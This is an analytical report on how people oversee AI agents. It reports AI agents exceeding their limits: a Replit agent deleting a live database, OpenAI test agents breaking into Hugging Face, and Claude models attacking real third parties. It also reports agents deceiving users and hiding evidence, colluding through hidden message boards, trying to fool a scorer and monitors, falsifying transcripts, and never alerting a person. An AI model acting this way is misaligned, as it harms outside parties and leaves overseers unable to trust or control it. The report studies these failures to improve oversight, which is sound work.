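This is plausible, but experienced users still interrupt in only 9% of turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns and that each prompt sets off around ten actions. At those averages, an experienced user interrupts about once every three sessions, or once every 110 actions, and a new user about once every five sessions.

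People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A user can also interrupt an agent without having watched it, for example by returning to find it hanging and pressing Escape.

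Some interruptions clearly come from users watching the agent work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which a user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Automatic approval and interruptions may rise with experience partly because of who keeps using the agent. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and they probably give it harder jobs, which need more correction. The two averages also don't show that the same people both use automatic approval more and interrupt more. Many of the interruptions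 could come from sessions in which users still approved each step.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. Its later study of 1,053 testers supports these doubts about approval. But even if approval is a weak safeguard, monitoring may be too, and the rate at which people interrupt agents doesn't include the mistakes nobody noticed.

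The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Such stops are useful for oversight because they don't depend on anyone watching. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

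Human involvement falls as tasks get harder. In the API sample, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step is impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. Reading all the output is not much easier, because Claude Code writes about 2,400 words per turn on average, which takes about ten minutes to read.

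### Whether agents get too little autonomy

Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already have worked for longer. It also cites METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

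The comparison with METR is weak, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. An agent might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, so a 42-minute turn could already be near the model's limit.

The smooth growth is more suggestive, but it depends on who was using the product. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, and the models presumably hadn't got worse. New users can lower this measure, and existing users can raise it by taking on bigger projects, even if the models stay the same.

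Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded. If its ratings are right, people gave the agent more freedom as it improved, as one would expect if autonomy was keeping up with ability. This doesn't show that the agent could still have handled much more autonomy than people gave it.

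A model may be able to run for two hours when users let it run for less, but how much they should check its work depends on how much harm a mistake could do. When Anthropic announced in August that auto mode would become the default on most plans, it reported that team and enterprise customers who had already adopted it shipped about 25% more pull requests. Those customers had chosen auto mode themselves, so they may already have been keener users, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure errors.

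### Plans and permission prompts

In Anthropic's figures from summer 2026, people approved 97% of Claude's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. If only 3% of the proposed commands deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% too. The settings people chose are better evidence that they would rather not answer at all:

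- 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which switches the prompts off.
- 62% of users had at some time used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows certain shell commands automatically, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

In bypass mode, neither a person nor an automated reviewer examines a command before it runs. The 25% figure includes any of these sessions that ran in a sandbox where little could go wrong.

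Many of the rules also allow more than their owners may realize. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program permits almost everything, because such a program can delete files or send data anywhere. Anthropic found such rules among 43% of users and a rule allowing any shell command among another 5%, though it is unclear from its wording whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Auto mode now suspends these broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it.

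*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

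The 80 cases are about 28% of the reports, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts switched off. The two figures cover different sets of users, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the count alone is not evidence that people who switch off prompts have more accidents than people who click through them.

People reject plans thirteen times as often as commands, probably in part because plans are easier to judge. The user sees a plan before the work starts. It is written in ordinary language and concerns what she wants, which she knows better than the agent does. Commands come up in the middle of the job and may be hard to read, and work stops until she answers.

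The division of labor between users and Claude fits this explanation. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts concern execution decisions, which users mostly leave to Claude.

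However, sending back a plan takes little effort, and many rejections are probably requests for a better plan, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than average or have a harder task.

The contrast suggests that a person's attention is more useful when reviewing the plan than when answering a long series of prompts. If an agent is going to delete 4,000 customer records, it should state this in the plan rather than leave it for the 60th prompt. But a plan contains only what the agent expects to do and chooses to mention. In the login fix, a plan to "repair the login check and run the tests" would have given no warning of a command that uploads the password file. Approving plans can catch misunderstandings early, but guarding against unexpected actions along the way requires an automated check on each step or limits on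 what the agent can reach.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared private information about how they used and monitored those models.

METR judged that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. Even a small one would hardly be plausible if people examined everything the agents did, which implies that the review had gaps. The executive summary doesn't give the percentage of the agents' work that a person reviews.

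Automated monitors check some of the work that people don't read. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that they caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempts, and a real agent does much of its planning in writing that a monitor can read.

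METR's findings on how agents report their work are more worrying for ordinary users. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. The deception included lying to users, discouraging them from looking into a false statement, and erasing evidence.

"Routinely" applies to hard tasks. METR drew its examples from published safety reports, incidents that companies disclosed to it, and cheating on its own tests, all of which concentrate on bad behavior. The two agents that wrote papers for the shadow evaluations mostly reported real results. But an agent's closing summary is evidently least reliable on difficult jobs, which are also the jobs where people seem to be least involved.

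METR may have understated the problems. The companies could withdraw silently at any point and remove private information about themselves. METR stands by its conclusions but says that, partly to preserve its working relationships, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### What developers check and skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week.

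The developers did much of their work before the agent started. They wrote files of standing instructions and lists of things it must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent, broke the work into small pieces, and sometimes wrote the hardest few lines themselves to guide it. One developer had learned from a messy project not to go "completely hands-off", because the agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later, and make a different one.

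The interviewed developers rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users become active monitors. However, the interviews took place earlier and with different products, and these developers gave agents small jobs that finished quickly, so there was less to watch. Their accounts also show how people can interrupt an agent without monitoring it. Several noticed trouble from crude signs, such as a job taking too long. One found that correcting an agent that had gone off course seldom worked, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Stopping the agent this way would count as an interruption in Anthropic's records.

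The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and how carefully they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One developer on a large shared system read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on his team knowing exactly how the code worked. Another, who was building a demo prototype, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Both choices make sense under the cost formula, since an error in a prototype does little damage.

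Between these extremes, the developers used shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | Anything the agent did differently |
| Accepting code that passes its tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Skimming the changes and the agent's summary | A small error in a file that looks routine |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | Errors that only a specialist would recognize |

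Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Rereading adds to the work, because an agent asked for a fix may also change things elsewhere. The developer then has to review the whole result again, so a change that goes through four rounds can require four reviews.

Trusting an agent's work in an unfamiliar area is the most troubling of the four, because careful reading doesn't solve the problem. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Any record would show this code as reviewed, but he could have caught only the errors that a beginner can see. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps little if both make the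 same mistake.

Interviews can't measure how many errors these habits let through, and the 17 interviewees, who came from well-funded technology firms, aren't typical. In a larger survey, Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Under the cost formula, however, the level of checking should depend on the task. A cautious developer may be wasting time checking trivial edits while a trusting colleague leaves a risky one unchecked.

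Salerno and colleagues found more sensitivity to risk. The practitioners they studied were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access but were stricter about sensitive data, administrative powers, destructive actions and anything outside the task. The two findings can both be true, because a developer may give an agent the same freedom for writing code as for testing it and still refuse it access to the customer database. People also state stricter principles than they follow, and Salerno and colleagues' participants said that time pressure affected how closely they checked.

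Many developers would hand over more work to agents under the right conditions. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them, most said they wanted reliable agents. More than half of the answers also called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes they could undo. Those developers wanted a smaller *L* as well as a smaller *p*. Many developers also found supervising agents mentally demanding, though most said agents had reduced their workload.

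Practitioners also want a refusal to block more than one command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. At present, if someone refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent may soon propose another that empties it.

### What scientists check and refuse to delegate

Developers can run a program to see whether it works, but scientists often have no such test, and they have to defend their methods as well as their results. In November 2026, Ai2, a research institute that builds AI models and tools for scientists, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences.

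Several of the scientists checked an agent's answers against the original publications instead of trusting its summaries. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools retrieving only studies that support a favored idea. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal such selective retrieval, because every cited paper might be real and correctly described. A reviewer would have to know which papers the agent had left out. The scientists also wanted to know which files the agent had opened and whether it had followed the method they asked for.

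The scientists were most willing to give AI time-consuming routine work, such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. They disagreed about other uses. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist wouldn't use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist thought it could help write routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about showing AI another person's unpublished work, which reviewers are supposed to keep confidential.

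Some of the reluctance came from wanting to learn rather than from concern about errors. An early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach to students later. The cost formula does not count the practice a trainee loses even when an agent does the job perfectly. Ai2 points out that a task worth automating for an experienced scientist may be worth doing by hand for a beginner.

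Ai2 calls the study exploratory. The participants came from a network it had built through earlier surveys, and they discussed both tools they already used and what they expected from more independent ones. They may change their minds about what they would refuse to delegate once those more independent agents exist.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate, so the biologist's refusal isn't the general rule. They followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for greater expertise, which would make a mistake harder to spot.

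Most of these exchanges probably didn't involve an agent working alone. Two of the three researchers work at OpenAI, and the third is its paid contractor. Some of the remaining two-thirds of requests may also have been checked. A scientist might open the cited paper in another window and read it, as Ai2's interviewees described, but in ChatGPT's records this looks the same as accepting the answer without checking it.

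## Incidents in which agents acted without anyone watching

Usage records show how people normally supervise agents, but they contain little evidence of what an unwatched agent does when it goes badly wrong. The best evidence comes from incidents, most of which happened in 2026 during cybersecurity tests for which the testers had switched off the usual safeguards. Two cases from everyday use show similar behavior.

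In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. By his public account, the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to change nothing without his permission. It then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly because he was working with the agent at the time, and he got the data back.

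A year later, someone in Australia asked an agent to book a place in an early-morning gym class. According to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which cites media reports, the agent broke into the gym's system and removed another customer's reservation. The user hadn't intended this, and the other customer had no chance to supervise the agent.

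### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. OpenAI wrote its own report, which the investigators didn't see before publication or try to confirm.

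OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the break-in worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity safeguards off.

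Roughly 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness didn't lead to the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

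Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They held back from submitting them because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify cheats. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used no such check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

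| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the software store, where they are already leaving messages |
| July 4 to 7 | Their activity causes an outage; OpenAI investigates, pauses some tests, replaces the store and restarts |
| July 8 | Agents set up new message boards |
| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
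| July 11 | Agents get their first files from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 and run their own code there by about 16:00 |
| July 12 | Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped on July 12, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs.

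An outage led OpenAI to investigate in early July, eight days after agents had gained administrator access. The company closed that route, but the new agents still had impossible tasks and a shared store, and they were exchanging messages again within a day of the restart. The attack escalated in about eleven hours, so someone checking once a day could have missed it until the agents were deep inside another company's systems.

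Limits on individual agents didn't contain the group either. The agent that started the main board had little budget left when a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget appeared. The first agent passed its notes to the newcomer, which then organized the work of hundreds of other agents.

The investigators' remit didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it is unclear why OpenAI didn't stop the agents sooner. They note that, according to a presentation by OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

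### Why no agent alerted a person

The agents generally recognized that they were out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues ran automated classifiers on 10 to 30 transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning and actions, and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. Many acknowledged that it wasn't, including one that then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

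Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, and another kept using stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that there was no user to tell. The search was automated and may have missed a few cases, but these probably would not change the overall pattern.

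The lack of a user partly explains this silence. Claude Code fairly often stops to ask for clarification, but it normally has a user who can answer. An agent in a mass test may have no obvious way to contact anybody. Still, the agents that remarked on the problem didn't look for a way to report it, although agents on the same board had searched persistently for ways into another company's servers.

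The agents did ask one another for permission. One had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset, wondered whether doing so would be manipulative, and asked the other agents on the board to approve or veto it. Another agent vetoed it, and the first complied. This shows that the agents could pause, describe a doubtful action and accept a refusal. But the agents they consulted were also trying to cheat, so the board was a poor substitute for a person with authority over the test.

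A person could have told the agents that many of the tasks were broken. Checking a sample of tasks before launch might also have revealed this, and would have taken far less work than supervising tens of thousands of agents.

### An attack that a maintainer stopped

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident the same month. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It switched off the misuse filters and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

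Nine of those runs were among the 43 by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was among the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the 44 runs by five other models.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

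The maintainer's refusal was a success for output review, but the circumstances favored it. Maintainers, unlike the testers who approved Anthropic's planted commands, expect strangers to send them bad code. AISI was also lucky, because the person who stopped its agent didn't work there and had no part in the test.

The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and shut down every run within an hour. The alert may have come up to three days after the first action because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live.

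AISI has since added live monitoring, tightened internet access and changed how it designs tests. It had resumed most of its testing by October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AISI's incident report mentions no attempt by the agents to consult AISI staff. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

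### What Mythos 5 did and what it answered when asked

AISI couldn't at first tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real people. The model had called them "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the run from just before the attack in a harmless simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

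With about four such additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Even with 16, it carried out the attack every time it resumed the task. After the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer must be an AI, though a human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers counted supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

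An agent's assurance that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence of what it will do late in a long and difficult task. The finding also gives some support to using automated reviewers. The model could often recognize the boundary when it was only asked about it, so a separate reviewer with no task to finish might recognize it too.

### Why newer models behaved better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason found in its written reasoning.

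| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
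| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly held back when an attack seemed impractical and might go further where attacking is easier.

Newer models weren't always better. Among the OpenAI models, the rate rose with each release. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this increase. But GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

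The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says they disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

Anthropic hypothesizes that changes to its training are responsible. In support, the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that biased reasoning like Mythos 5's has generally declined across its released models. Adding more exercises in good conduct to the training also reduced such reasoning on a separate test.

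AISI's researchers can't rule out that the newer models simply recognize when someone is testing their behavior. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Models that suspect a test generally don't attack.

Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic's training experiment is evidence of a cause, but it measured how models reason on a test, not what they do to real people. AISI found that awareness rose as behavior improved, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. When Anthropic replicated one of its incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI measured far lower rates for the two newer models, 1% and 0.3%, in different scenarios.

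If training explains the improvement, it should carry over at least partly to ordinary, unreviewed jobs. If awareness of being tested explains it, an agent that sees no sign of a test could behave worse than its test results suggest.

### Four cases in Anthropic's own records

Anthropic found four other cases by searching its records of past tests. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. A mistake in the setup, which an outside partner had built, left internet access open. The four cases cover seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

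| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
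| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realized otherwise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties | Had been unable to abort its task |

Opus 4.7's mistake is the easiest to imagine in an office, where an agent might email the wrong one of two customers with the same name. The model almost never questioned whether the company was a permitted target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a short exchange with a person might well have stopped it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name.

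The research model stopped by itself, but this may have been luck rather than greater care, since it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays. Anthropic hasn't yet studied the Opus 4.6 case in the same depth, but that case suggests giving agents a way to hand a task back as a practical precaution. The agents that wrote rejected papers in the shadow evaluations also had no such option.

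### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic reported at the end of July 2026 that neither it nor its partner had known about the open connection until additional monitoring revealed it that month. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the cases.

That search relied on an agent and missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting records for METR. The batch contained the Opus 4.6 case from January, a break-in of the kind the search was meant to find. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

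Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases again, but no others as severe. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to review them all.

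The clean result is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on what share of cases the search catches. The search found all four known cases again, which is a useful but small check, because a search that misses half of all cases would still find all four about one time in 16. The known cases also resembled one another, and a scan for internet access would probably miss damage that an agent did entirely inside a company's own systems.

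Auditors have to interpret transcripts as well as find the right ones. In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' own account of their beliefs.

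An automated reviewer can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the agent's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The reviewer in auto mode, which doesn't read the agent's commentary, would have blocked two of the three main cases. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior, though Anthropic already knew what they had to look for.

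Many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a person would need roughly 100 hours to read one of two million. Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on agents to read them, which cost about $400,000 in model use over six days. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but aren't confident that they would have noticed it.

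The records weren't fully reliable, because about 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that the agent had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, apparently meant to fool an imagined scorer rather than a person. More skillful changes would have been harder to detect. A company that may need to audit its agents should therefore keep the records where the agents can't alter them.

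After-the-fact audits helped in all these cases. Anthropic notified the affected parties, AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind, and both organizations changed how they run tests. But no audit could undo Opus 4.7's download of user data, and the January case shows how long such harm can go unnoticed when nobody has a reason to look.

### From security tests to ordinary work

These incidents can't show how often agents exceed their limits in normal use. Nearly all the agents had instructions to break into something, and they ran without safeguards that customers' agents have. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers it unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Both judgments are reasonable, though the gym booking suggests that an everyday request can occasionally lead to a break-in.

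These proportions don't give a general rate either. AISI's 10 runs in 122 come from one hard challenge, with a faulty prompt in some runs, and Mythos 5 made more than a third of the attempts. Anthropic's seven runs are a tiny share of 481 million transcripts, but most of those agents probably had no internet access, so they couldn't have attacked anyone online. Organizations can also publish only the cases they find, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

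Some of the conditions behind the incidents also occur in ordinary work. The agents often had a task with no permitted solution, access that nobody had properly checked, and no obvious person to ask. An accounting agent could be in the same position if its user asks it to make two ledgers agree when an invoice is missing. If it can edit both ledgers, it could invent an entry. Safeguards against hacking wouldn't stop it, and the books would balance, so people might not check them until the next audit.

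## How oversight is set by stakes and loosened by steps

In October 2026, Utah regulators decided how closely doctors should watch an AI that prescribes acne treatment. They limited what the AI may do according to how much harm a mistake could cause, and let physicians check less as evidence of safe performance builds up. Other institutions use one or both of these approaches, which each depend on how much a run of good results can prove.

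### Utah's acne pilot

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the one-year pilot began on October 5. Adults answer health questions and photograph their faces, and a system from the company Nolla Health chooses a treatment. The system can issue the prescription itself rather than only advise, but it has far less freedom than a coding agent. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can select only from treatments approved in advance.

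Utah's rule for choosing what to test closely resembles the cost formula. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. Nolla's system may prescribe creams and gels but no pills. Under what the office calls hard stops, the system must refuse or hand over certain patients, including minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

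Within those limits, review loosens in three stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of these stages, which largely matches the state's.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
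| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3, and KSL reports that stage 2 covers about 500 additional patients.

The pilot therefore moves from action approval to an after-the-fact audit of every case, and then of a sample. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed hard stops and the state's written approval. If it misses a benchmark, the pilot stays at its current stage. A severe adverse event returns the whole pilot to full human review.

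A licensed physician remains responsible for each prescription, even those no physician has read. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for physical harm the AI causes. Patients therefore have more protection than customers of a software factory, whose contracts usually disclaim liability.

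### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose the AI makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance that *n* cases in a row contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

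When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A clean run therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below 3/*n*, meaning that a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

After 100 clean cases, Nolla's AI could still be making a serious error in 3 of every 100 prescriptions. That rate may be tolerable for a skin cream, since few mistakes with one do serious damage, but it would be alarming for a heart drug. To show that an error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, the company would need 30,000 clean ones. A pilot of this size can't rule out rare disasters by counting errors, so protection against them has to come mostly from limits on what the AI may prescribe.

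The 250 and 1,250 in the table come from an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, counts this review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards in a commentary summarized in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

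The right *n* also depends on the error. The AI can miss a hard stop only in a patient who has one, so if 5 of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the AI correctly refuses all 5, the relevant *n* is 5. The approximation 3/*n* is poor for such small numbers, but under the exact equation, the AI could still be missing up to 45% of pregnant patients. If the AI refused 60 out of 60 fictional pregnant patients, that bound would fall to about 5%. The office says independent firms stress-test the AI's guardrails, and those stress tests could include this one.

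A 95% agreement rate is similarly imprecise. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 11%.

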